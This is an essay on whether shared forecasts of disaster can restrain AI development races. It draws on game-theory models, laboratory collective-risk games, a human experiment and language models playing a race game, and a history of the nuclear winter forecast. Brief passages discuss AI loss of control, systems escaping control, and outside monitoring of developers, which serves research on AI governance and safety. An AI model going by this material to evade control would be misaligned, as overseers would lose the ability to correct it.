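With *I* at 10 and π at one half, each player deploys once the system is worth more than 20. If it is worth 30 and *D* is 1,000, deploying brings −495 and following brings −500, so the player deploys. If the alternative were that nobody deployed, a player would deploy only if the system were worth more than 1,020. Tan calls the range between 20 and 1,020 the "suicide region", and it widens as the forecast gets worse.

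Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds back can expect to survive. Its payoff from waiting is about 0 rather than −500, so the expected loss from a failed first strike still counts against striking. A larger *D* therefore makes a first strike less attractive.

The cancellation therefore depends on assuming that if one player holds back, the other will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. A country facing a rival that accelerates is in the same situation in the model by Abraham and colleagues, and *c* drops out there too. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the countries in that model choose before the race begins, whereas in a race already under way the rival accelerates by default.

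Suppose instead that there is a chance *q* that the rival would also hold back, in which case nothing happens and both get 0. The expected loss from following falls to (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*, so deploying is better only if π*V* − *I* is greater than *q*(1 − π)*D*. In the example above, π*V* − *I* is 5. If *D* is 20, a player should hold back when *q* is above 50%. If *D* is 1,000, any *q* above 1% is enough. So a worse forecast does slow the race, unless each player is almost certain that the other will go ahead. *Against racing to AGI* makes a similar objection in words, accepting that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race but calling such certainty implausible.

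Even when *q* is zero, only the size of the disaster cancels out. The probability of disaster still affects the decision to deploy, because a system that fails is worth nothing to its owner. If a forecast persuades both players that π is one tenth instead of one half, the minimum value at which they deploy rises from 20 to 100.

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not shock rivals into cooperation, as many people expect of a "Chernobyl moment", because it would only raise the players' estimate of *D*. This holds only if the accident changes none of their other beliefs. An accident could also teach developers that their systems fail more often than they had thought, which lowers π. And because everyone sees it, each developer may come to think the others are more likely to hold back, which raises *q*. Both changes would slow deployment.

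The risk of an accident could even speed up the race when each developer thinks it is the safer one. Suppose a developer believes its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. With *D* at 1,000, following brings −600 and deploying a system worth 30 brings −495. Deploying would be better even if the system were worth nothing. Tan calls the extra motive a "saviour premium". It grows in proportion to *D*, so the developers who fear disaster most have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their part in the race with claims of this kind. A joint forecast of the damage would only strengthen this motive, but a joint assessment of safety practices might remove it from at least one developer, since two developers can't each be safer than the other.

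A frightening forecast could also work through governments. Tan proposes that developers post collateral and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification, or that the winner share the prize. In the example, the loser's share would have to be a third of the prize when *D* is 20 and nearly half when *D* is 1,000. The collateral would have to be twice *D*. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against global ruin, though smaller sums would still help.

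Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They show that splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms in this model also race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### When a pause can still win

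In the models by Abraham and colleagues and by Tan, a player that holds back does not lower the danger if its rival goes ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets a cautious player lower the danger by winning, as Armstrong and colleagues had done. Two states compete to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all economically relevant fields. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, a figure based on expert surveys. A state that pauses to work on safety may still win, and its system is then safe.

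Under the paper's main settings, in a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched states, a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time. Pausing becomes the best reply to a pausing rival when the loss from catastrophe reaches 1.6 times the value of a safe win, and to a racing rival when it reaches 8.9 times that value. Above 8.9, both states pause without needing to trust each other. A state that pauses while its rival races still wins 18% of the time, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If the loss is large enough, this reduction outweighs the better chance of winning that racing would bring.

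Both thresholds fall if the race is harder to predict. When racing against a pausing rival wins only 68% of the time, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2.

When one rival is ahead, the same forecast of disaster can persuade the leader to pause but not the laggard. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. If both states believe the loss from a disaster would be twice the prize, the leader does best to pause whatever its rival does, while the laggard does best to race, since a cautious leader gives it a better chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion". If both believe the loss would be four times the prize, the laggard pauses too.

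Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, and that a moratorium may be closer than most people assume. They rely mostly on open letters, opinion polls and summit declarations from 2023 to 2025. These show that concern has spread, but governments and companies gave up little by signing the letters and declarations.

### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

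The models so far treat restraint as a choice made once, or once a round. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The more capable firm sets the frontier. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits, at a rate that rises or stays the same as the gap widens. A firm that pauses after crossing the threshold remains in danger until the threshold catches up with the frontier.

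Each firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and fall at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If both race, profits grow at α − β. If both pace, meaning they advance along the threshold at speed *g*, profits grow more slowly, at *g*(α − β), but without risk.

Because the danger in a race can keep rising, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it with an effective hazard, λ. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is with the real, changing rate. If firms discount future profits at a rate *r*, the values of the two courses, per unit of current profit, are:

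- Joint pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))
- Joint racing: 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing when λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β). Here λ is the rate of disaster that the firms accept by racing, and the right-hand side is the extra profit growth that racing brings.

For example, suppose α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, in arbitrary units of time. The extra growth from racing is 0.5. If λ is 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 and racing is worth 0.345. If λ is 0.3, racing is worth 0.43 and both firms prefer it.

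That both firms prefer pacing doesn't mean that they will pace. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − *g*)α of its own growth, which is 1 in the example, and the rival's progress keeps eating into its profits. There are therefore two cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh look first at equilibria in which the firms respond only to the current levels of capability and safety, and they find three regions:

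| Effective hazard λ | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

In the middle region, firms can be stuck in a race that both regret. With λ at 0.9, suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival never slows. If the leader slows until the rival catches up and then races, it gets 0.340. If it races from the start, it gets 0.345, so it races. Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains from slowing for a while even against a rival that never does, because the leader's own capability determines the danger and the benefit of a short period of safety outweighs the lost ground.

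In this model, a shared forecast would raise both firms' estimate of the hazard, λ. If λ rises from 0.3 to 0.9, pacing becomes possible and both firms want it, but each still needs a reason to expect the other to slow. If λ rises to 1.2, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

A pessimistic forecast can also weaken the incentive to cooperate. Warnings about AI often include the claim that safety research is hard, which in this model means a lower *g*. Suppose the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, so that λ doesn't depend on *g*. If *g* falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the cutoffs rise to 0.8 and 1.6, because keeping pace with slower safety research means giving up more growth. With λ at 1.2, racing is ruled out when *g* is 0.5, but both outcomes are possible when *g* is 0.2.

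If the frontier is already far above the threshold, firms race even under the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much profit and leave them in danger for too long. A forecast may change nothing if both firms accept it only at that stage.

### Hidden progress and doubtful rivals

The firms in this basic model always see each other's capabilities. Real companies have internal AI systems that outsiders can't see, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a firm deploys a new system. The system earns profits, adds to the danger and becomes visible to the rival only after deployment. The delay makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly speeds up keeps its lead even after its rival finds out.

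Belief in the danger can make up for some of this secrecy. With the same numbers as before and a hazard that doesn't change with distance, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about 0.09 units of time if the hazard is 0.6, and up to about 0.61 if it is 0.9. If the hazard is above 1, they can sustain it with any delay. But whenever there is a delay, joint racing is also a Nash equilibrium, however high the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal progress.

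Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) had examined a starker case, in which a firm that stops can't start again and only further development creates danger. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where a further advance would add less to profits than to the risk. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too. If firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

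Firms may also doubt that their rivals are rational. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops, and they study a setting in which two rational firms would both like to stop immediately. If trust in the rival's rationality is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster. If it is high, two rational firms almost always stop. As in Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race, the suspicion that a few rivals are determined to race can lead everyone else to race too, even though they all understand the danger.

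Better monitoring doesn't always help. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, while much faster detection restores it. Tan argues that monitoring would calm the early stage of a race, when both players could see that neither was close, but that a player that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first.

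Rivals can also attack each other's projects. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the United States and China as rivals that can do this. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, loss of control and proliferation. A forecast of shared loss could make both governments notice these risks, but each would also have to believe that the other had stopped its sabotage.

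### Which assumptions fit AI companies

Tan's assumption that a rival is certain to deploy describes most of the race poorly. The leading companies watch one another closely, and when one publicly endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, three others did the same within hours. The assumption fits better in the last weeks before a decisive launch, or against a competitor that nobody can observe. In those cases, a company convinced of the danger might deploy anyway.

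A company with a clear lead sets the frontier, so it can lower the danger for everyone by pausing alone. A sufficiently alarming forecast could persuade it to do so. One of several closely matched companies can't lower the danger this way, because the others would keep advancing the frontier. It is in the same position as the countries modelled by Abraham and colleagues, and a forecast will persuade it to slow down only if it expects the others to do the same. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both described this position in January 2026, when they said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. However, firms in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a joint pause to a joint race, so these remarks don't show which game the companies are in.

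A company and a government may weigh the loss differently. In the September model, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, so a forecast can convince the firm that disaster is more likely, but not that it would be worse than going out of business. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. The people who run AI companies presumably do count some of that harm, if only because they live in the same society, but shareholders may not pay them to do so.

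The assumption of a steady safety threshold is perhaps the hardest to defend. According to *Against racing to AGI*, advocates of racing often argue that alignment research needs advanced systems, both to study and to do some of the research. To the extent they are right, slowing capabilities also slows safety research, and pacing improves safety less than the model predicts.

Finally, Abraham and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh all give both players the same estimate of the danger from the start, though real companies may disagree about it. These models can show what happens once rivals accept a common forecast, but not how rivals who start with very different estimates would come to accept one.

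## Laboratory games about avoiding a shared disaster

Models of AI races assume that rivals already accept the same forecast. Experimenters can create that situation with real people by telling everyone in a group the same odds of the same disaster, then letting them decide what to do with their money. Psychologists and economists have run such games since the 2000s, mostly with climate change in mind. Players often cooperate when they know exactly what it takes to avoid the disaster, but seldom otherwise.

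### The collective-risk game

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) devised the standard version of this game for groups of six. Each player starts with €40 and in each of ten rounds pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. Players can't talk, but after each round they see what everyone paid. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, they keep whatever they have left. If it holds less, they lose that money with a probability they know from the start.

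The target is half of the group's €240, so a fair share is €20 each. Milinski and colleagues tested three levels of risk. *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reports how many groups succeeded at each level. The expected earnings follow from the rules.

| Chance of losing everything if the group misses the target | Each player's earnings if all pay €20 | Expected earnings if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
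|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 | None |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 10% |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 50% |

Groups that faced a 10% risk of disaster were better off ignoring it. At 90%, the game is a coordination game with one equilibrium where everyone pays €20 and another where nobody pays anything. Half the groups at 90% still narrowly missed the target. Every player knew the odds and knew that the others did too, so disbelief in the forecast can't explain the failures. Some players probably doubted that the others would pay enough, or hoped that they would pay more.

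Communication helps with that doubt. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a version by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues in which the risk was 50% and a computer made each player's payments for the first three rounds. When everyone had paid €2 a round, non-binding pledges raised the share of groups that reached the target from 50% to 70%. When the computer had charged half the players €4 a round and the other half nothing, pledges raised success from 20% to 60%, because the richer players could signal early that they would make up the difference. The compulsory payments also change players' incentives. A player who has already paid €6 has €34 left, which is worth €17 on average if the group fails, compared with €20 if everyone finishes paying a fair share.

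Cooperation is harder when some players face more danger than others. In an experiment by Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 88% of groups avoided the disaster when all players had equal money and equal risk. Only 13% avoided it when two players had €80 each, four had €20 each, and the poorer players were also more likely to lose their money. Similarly, a forecast that both rival AI developers accept could fail to bring about cooperation if it predicts that the developer with more to contribute will suffer less.

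The wording of a forecast may matter too. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, readers of climate reports tend to underestimate high probabilities expressed in phrases such as "very likely", and putting numerical ranges beside the words reduces the error. Half of the groups succeeded when the risk was 90%, but only a tenth did when it was 50%, so people who underestimate the risk in a warning could cooperate much less.

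### Uncertain losses and uncertain thresholds

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay. Real forecasts are vaguer about how much damage a disaster would do and at what point it would begin. The economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested these two kinds of uncertainty separately in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*.

Four hundred students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. In the simplest version the threshold was 150 chips, so an equal share was ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which cost €6. Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone saw these figures, which were non-binding.

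In the other versions, the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20, the threshold was a random number between 100 and 200, or both were random. After the players had bought their chips, a computerised spinning wheel picked the random values in front of them. Ten groups played each version.

| What players knew | Average chips pledged per group | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
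|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of €15, threshold of 150 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Loss of €10–20, threshold of 150 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss of €15, threshold of 100–200 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Loss of €10–20, threshold of 100–200 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the loss did no harm because it never changed anyone's best choice. Suppose the other nine players buy 15 chips each. A player who buys none saves €6 but gives up €0.75 in payments from the missing chips and brings the disaster on the whole group. That player ends up worse off whether the loss is €10 or €20.

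Uncertainty about the threshold does change the best choice. When the threshold is 150, the 150th chip determines whether everyone loses €15. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. Adding the usual €0.05, an expensive chip brings its buyer €0.20 and costs €1, though it is worth €2 to the group of ten. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again, because all ten would be better off if everyone bought 20 chips, but each does better by leaving the expensive ones to the others.

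These players met the first two of the four conditions for a shared forecast to bring about restraint. They believed the forecast and had good reason to think everyone else did, but the payoffs did not favor restraint.

Players also became less honest in their pledges when the threshold was uncertain. When it was known, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. With an uncertain threshold, players pledged slightly more, but about four in five bought fewer chips than they had pledged. In a questionnaire afterwards, players described their proposals as a way to get others to contribute. Generous public commitments to AI safety may be equally unreliable if companies face the same incentives.

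Even an uncertain threshold raised contributions by more than half compared with no threshold. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) included a version of the game with the same chips but no disaster. Groups bought 49 chips on average in that version, compared with 77 when the threshold was uncertain and 151 when it was known. But nine of the ten groups facing an uncertain threshold still had no chance of avoiding the disaster, and the tenth had only a 7% chance.

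### The dividing line

If the possible thresholds cover a range of *R* chips, each chip bought within that range is worth €15/*R* + €0.05 to its buyer. This covers the chip's €1 price only if *R* is at most about 15.8. In general, there is too much uncertainty when the range exceeds *X*/(*c* − *b*), where *X* is the loss, *c* the price of an expensive chip and *b* the payment each player gets from it.

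Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the formula with 500 students. All five versions had an average threshold of 150.

| Possible thresholds | Value of one more expensive chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 only | Up to €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
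| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups that fell short in the 145–155 version still had at least a 30% chance of escaping disaster. With a range of 140–160, no group escaped. Behaviour changed abruptly between these two versions, close to where the formula predicted, though pledges became gradually less reliable beyond that point.

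Under the formula, a greater loss also moves the line, so it can support cooperation without a more precise forecast. With a loss of €100, the line would be at 105 chips, and even the 100–200 range would support cooperation in theory, though Barrett and Dannenberg did not test this. The formula suggests that a forecast of utter ruin could work even if it is vague about when ruin begins, provided that each rival counts the whole loss as its own. A company may not, since it can lose no more than it has.

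Unlike the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, real AI developers can't see the safety threshold, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before it could escape control. If their forecast covers a wide range of possible thresholds, one company's extra restraint removes only a small part of the risk, and that company bears the whole burden. Players in the games at least knew how likely each possible threshold was. Later experiments have found that cooperation also suffers when players don't know this, which is closer to the developers' position.

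Rivals may also be unsure how long they have. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020) describes an experiment in which players didn't know when they had to reach the target. They gave generously early on, but their contributions were more unequal than when the deadline was certain.

### Early-warning signals

Uncertainty about a threshold may shrink as the danger gets closer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a warning partway through a game helps groups avoid disaster. Groups that got a warning began with a wide range of possible thresholds and unexpectedly learned halfway through that the range had narrowed. Cutting the uncertainty by 70% had no effect. Cutting it by 90% raised total contributions to about the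 level of groups that had known the threshold from the start, and more than doubled the chance of avoiding disaster compared with groups that got no warning. According to Lancaster University's *Uncertainty and cooperation in the fight against climate change*, groups need to know the threshold to within about 10% of its true value.

A real warning might also reveal that the danger is nearer than anyone thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 online players in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens and could contribute up to four in each of ten rounds. If a group's total contributions fell short of a threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining tokens. In the warning versions, players first learned that the threshold lay between 50 and 150 tokens. After five rounds,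 they learned that it now lay between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155, depending on the version.

Both warnings raised contributions immediately, but mostly too late. Only 28% of groups with the vaguer warning and 36% of those with the more precise one reached 150 tokens, compared with 28% of groups that had faced a threshold of 100–200 from the beginning. These differences could easily be due to chance. The limit on contributions explains much of the failure. A group that had contributed 60 tokens by halfway, roughly what the researchers' model predicts for a cooperative group, still needed 90 more, and its five players could contribute at most 100 in the remaining rounds.

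With the more precise warning, every group passed 100 tokens, the average threshold they had first expected, compared with 80% of groups without a warning. An alarming late forecast might therefore persuade rivals to do what was already necessary under an earlier, milder forecast.

Even when groups knew the exact threshold, they were less likely to reach it if it was higher. Every group succeeded at a threshold of 100, but only 64% did at 150. At 100, a player who contributes a fair share keeps 20 tokens if the group succeeds, while one who contributes nothing and causes the group to fail keeps 4. At 150, the fair share leaves only 10. Players are still better off if everyone cooperates, but they gain less for taking the risk that someone else won't contribute. AI companies that would have to give up three-quarters of their growth would be in a similar position even with a perfect forecast.

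### People in a race between AI developers

Players in these games lose nothing by finishing behind one another, whereas a race has a prize for being first. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added such a prize to an online game that 340 people completed in pairs. Each player ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. The company further ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's money, worth £2.

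A player who won or tied risked a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Unsafe choices could harm a rival only by helping the player beat it. The game therefore tests how people race when each risks only their own earnings, so it can't show how they would respond to a shared loss.

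From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. In a planned comparison, Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference between the two higher levels. In a nine-round race, two players who always stay safe earn 59 units each. Two who always choose unsafe development can expect about 27 each when the maximum risk is 60% and 7 when it is 90%, so the 90% risk should have deterred players far more than the 60% risk.

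A likely reason it didn't is that a little unsafe development raises expected earnings at every level of risk. A player whose rival always chooses safe development can win the whole prize with a single unsafe round. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one unsafe round in a nine-round race carries a risk of only 10%, and it raises expected earnings from 59 units to about 99.

The rival's previous choice predicted players' behaviour better than the level of risk did. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high after the rival had chosen unsafe development. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These findings are less secure than the study's title suggests, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them only after their planned comparisons had failed. The effect of falling behind was statistically significant in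 one version of their full analysis but not in another, and they caution against reading either pattern as cause and effect. The patterns fit the formal models, in which a belief that the rival is racing can outweigh a forecast of danger.

### Language models in the same race

AI systems might one day advise the people who run such races, or compete in them. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the human players in the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

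Humans and models differed more in their patterns of play than in their averages. Pham and colleagues grouped all the players by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. Human players appeared in all eleven, while most models kept to a few. For example, 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three mostly cautious patterns. Telling a model that it ran a company with the greatest appetite for risk, instead of the smallest, raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points among the models tested this way. People's own appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, hardly predicted their play.

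A model can also produce plausible moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 37% of questions that required working out the current state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. This is weak evidence about the stronger models, but it means that cautious moves are poor evidence that a model has weighed the danger.

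Researchers have also begun to put language models into games with a shared loss. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites one such game in which three models wrote the strategies. When players copied whichever strategies earned the most, larger groups drifted into selfish play and everyone in them earned little.

### From students to companies and states

The small stakes in all these experiments may not be their most serious weakness. Barrett and Dannenberg's dividing line depends on the ratio of the loss to the cost of preventing it, so multiplying every sum by a million would not move it. Small sums do make it easier to be generous, though. The theory predicted that groups with an uncertain threshold would buy no chips, but they bought 77, mostly the ones that cost €0.10. Executives who answer to shareholders might behave more selfishly, closer to what the theory predicts.

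Students' attitudes to risk could also differ from those of people who found AI companies or run governments, but this seems to matter less than one might expect. Most of Barrett and Dannenberg's players were risk-averse, but they did not play discernibly differently from the others, and the AI race experiment gave a similar result. One unreliable member mattered more. In 2012, two of the twenty ten-person groups with a known threshold failed, each because one person bought far fewer chips than promised.

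The number of players also matters. In a group of ten, buying a chip can benefit the group even if the buyer gets back only a tenth of its price, so a prisoner's dilemma can arise over a wide range of returns. With two players, the buyer must get back at least half the price for a chip to benefit the pair, so the range is narrower. An uncertain threshold should therefore harm cooperation less between two governments than it did among ten students, although none of these experiments tested this.

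Comparisons between versions of a game are probably more reliable guides than the success rates themselves. It is more reasonable to expect rivals to find cooperation easier when they know where the danger starts than to conclude that half of them will cooperate when the risk is 90%. Hurlstone and colleagues say that it is extremely difficult to match the numbers in a game to the real climate problem. Nobody can say whether a range of 100 tokens is as wide as the uncertainty that governments face, and for AI there is no agreed scale for measuring that uncertainty.

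Laboratory games also make the hardest part of cooperating easy, because players have no reason to suspect that the experimenter invented the danger to slow them down, and they can see what everyone contributed. A company reading its competitor's forecast has neither advantage. But companies and states can sign contracts and punish cheats, which the students couldn't do. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone, rivals need to create their own penalties, such as trade restrictions. Wargames allow more of these moves and often use experienced officials, but they lack the control groups that make laboratory results easy to interpret.

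None of these experiments combines a prize for being first with a disaster that strikes every player. The collective-risk games have no race, and in the AI game a setback hurts only the company that has it. A small change to the AI game would combine the two by making one company's setback wipe out both companies' earnings. The game could then test whether players still respond to a rival's unsafe move with their own when each unsafe move adds to the danger for both.

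## Nuclear winter and the superpowers

Unlike the students in the laboratory games, the superpowers of the 1980s had reason to distrust each other's forecasts. In 1983, American scientists forecast that smoke from a nuclear war would darken and freeze much of the Northern Hemisphere, including the country that fired first. Within months, Soviet scientists announced that their own calculations agreed. This was probably the closest the Cold War rivals came to accepting the same forecast of a loss both would suffer. Historians still dispute whether it changed either side's actions.

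### From burning cities to failed harvests

The term "nuclear winter" comes from *Nuclear winter*, a 1983 paper in *Science* by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan. Their work grew out of research on how dust storms cool the surface of Mars, and at first they meant to study only the dust from nuclear explosions. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from burning cities and forests could also cool the ground, so the five added smoke to their model.

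In the predicted sequence, a warhead that explodes above a city ignites a large area at once, and the burning buildings and fuel give off black, oily smoke that rises several kilometres. In a firestorm, the heat carries some of the smoke into the stratosphere, the dry upper air where no rain falls to wash it out. The soot absorbs sunlight, warming the air around it while the ground below turns dark and cold. Warheads that explode at ground level, as they would against missile silos, also throw up fine dust that can stay in the stratosphere for about a year.

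Harvests would then fail. The 1815 eruption of Tambora, in Indonesia, cooled the world by only about 1°C, but the frosts that followed made 1816 "the year without a summer" in Europe and North America. According to Sagan's *Foreign Affairs* essay *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, a fall of 12 to 15°C would by itself end wheat and corn production in the United States. Many countries that had not been bombed would also starve, because they depend on imported grain.

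Turco and colleagues analyzed several dozen hypothetical wars. Sagan's essay details these four, with yields in megatons (one megaton equals a million tons of TNT).

| Imagined war | Total yield | Explosions | Share of yield on cities and industry | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5,000 | 10,400 | 20% | Sunlight at a few percent of normal; land below freezing for about three months |
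| Military targets only | 3,000 | 2,250 | 0% | Milder cooling, from dust alone |
| Cities only | 100 | 1,000 | 100% | Sunlight at a few percent of normal |
| Near all-out war, with harsher assumptions | 10,000 | 16,160 | 15% | Sunlight at about 0.1% of normal |

In the baseline war, 225 million tons of smoke lowered the average inland temperature from a normal 13°C to well below freezing. The cities-only result was the most surprising, because that war used less than 1% of the superpowers' explosive power. But for that war, Turco and colleagues also assumed that three times as much of the burned material in city centres would become smoke, so the choice of targets explains only part of the result.

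Sagan used these cases to set a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, beyond which a war could set off the catastrophe. The superpowers then had about 18,000 strategic warheads, meaning those intended for targets in each other's homelands. He estimated that the United States had passed the threshold around 1953 and the Soviet Union around 1966.

### How cold it would get

The 1983 model had only one dimension, altitude. It spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere from the start and left out winds and the oceans, whose stored heat would keep coasts warmer. Sagan expected a fuller calculation to reduce the cooling by about 30%, for example from 40°C to 30°C. Models with two or three dimensions lowered the estimate further, to around 10°C, according to the CIA's secret assessment *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984).

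The amount of smoke was just as uncertain. Two researchers working for the Pentagon estimated the smoke from wildfires around 3,500 hypothetical targets. Their total for July was more than 30 times smaller than the 1983 study's, and their total for January was almost 300 times smaller. In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985), a report Congress had required, US defence secretary Caspar Weinberger used this gap to show how little anyone knew.

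Official scientists nevertheless took the danger seriously. An internal 1983 study at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, since released, found that a full-scale nuclear war could cool continental land by up to 30°C (Portside, 2024). In December 1984 the National Academy of Sciences found a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone, unless the true values lay near the mild end of the uncertainty range or scientists had overlooked something that would reduce them.

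The best-known revision came in 1986, when Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had worked on early three-dimensional calculations, reappraised the forecast in *Foreign Affairs*. Their milder version became known as "nuclear autumn". Ridley, a commentator hostile to the theory, quotes Schneider's judgement that the first apocalyptic conclusions now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) cites a harsher critic, the climatologist Kerry Emanuel, who wrote in 1986 that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity".

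A nuclear autumn would still have been a catastrophe for farming. CIA analysts noted that even if the early research was wrong by a factor of ten, the cooling could significantly damage crops in some regions. But critics could now present every lower estimate as a retreat from the original forecast, and officials who had never wanted to act on it had a defensible reason to wait.

### How far the two sides shared the forecast

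Soviet scientists joined the discussion before the American paper came out. Georgy Golitsyn attended the April 1983 review near Boston, where almost a hundred scientists examined the results. By August, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Computer Center, had presented a report at a seminar in Erice, Sicily. They used a simplified American general circulation model, which simulates the atmosphere in three dimensions. Aleksandrov had obtained it on visits to the United States. Simulating one year took 40 hours on their Soviet computer and about eight minutes on an American Cray-1. They predicted that temperatures would fall by about 40°C over the United States.

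Sagan thanked his Soviet colleagues for independently confirming the forecast. The CIA thought they had mostly repeated American work, with mistakes. The Soviet scientists had put in the equivalent of about 700 million tons of smoke, treated dust as if it were soot, and assumed that the cloud would absorb all the sunlight, when 50 to 70% was more reasonable. The CIA reported that they admitted errors in private but kept presenting the severe results in public. Aleksandrov told foreign audiences that a nuclear war of any size would either wipe out humanity or reduce it to below a prehistoric level. Some Soviet climate scientists thought this claim went much too far. The CIA conceded that a few Western scientists considered the Soviet research original and useful.

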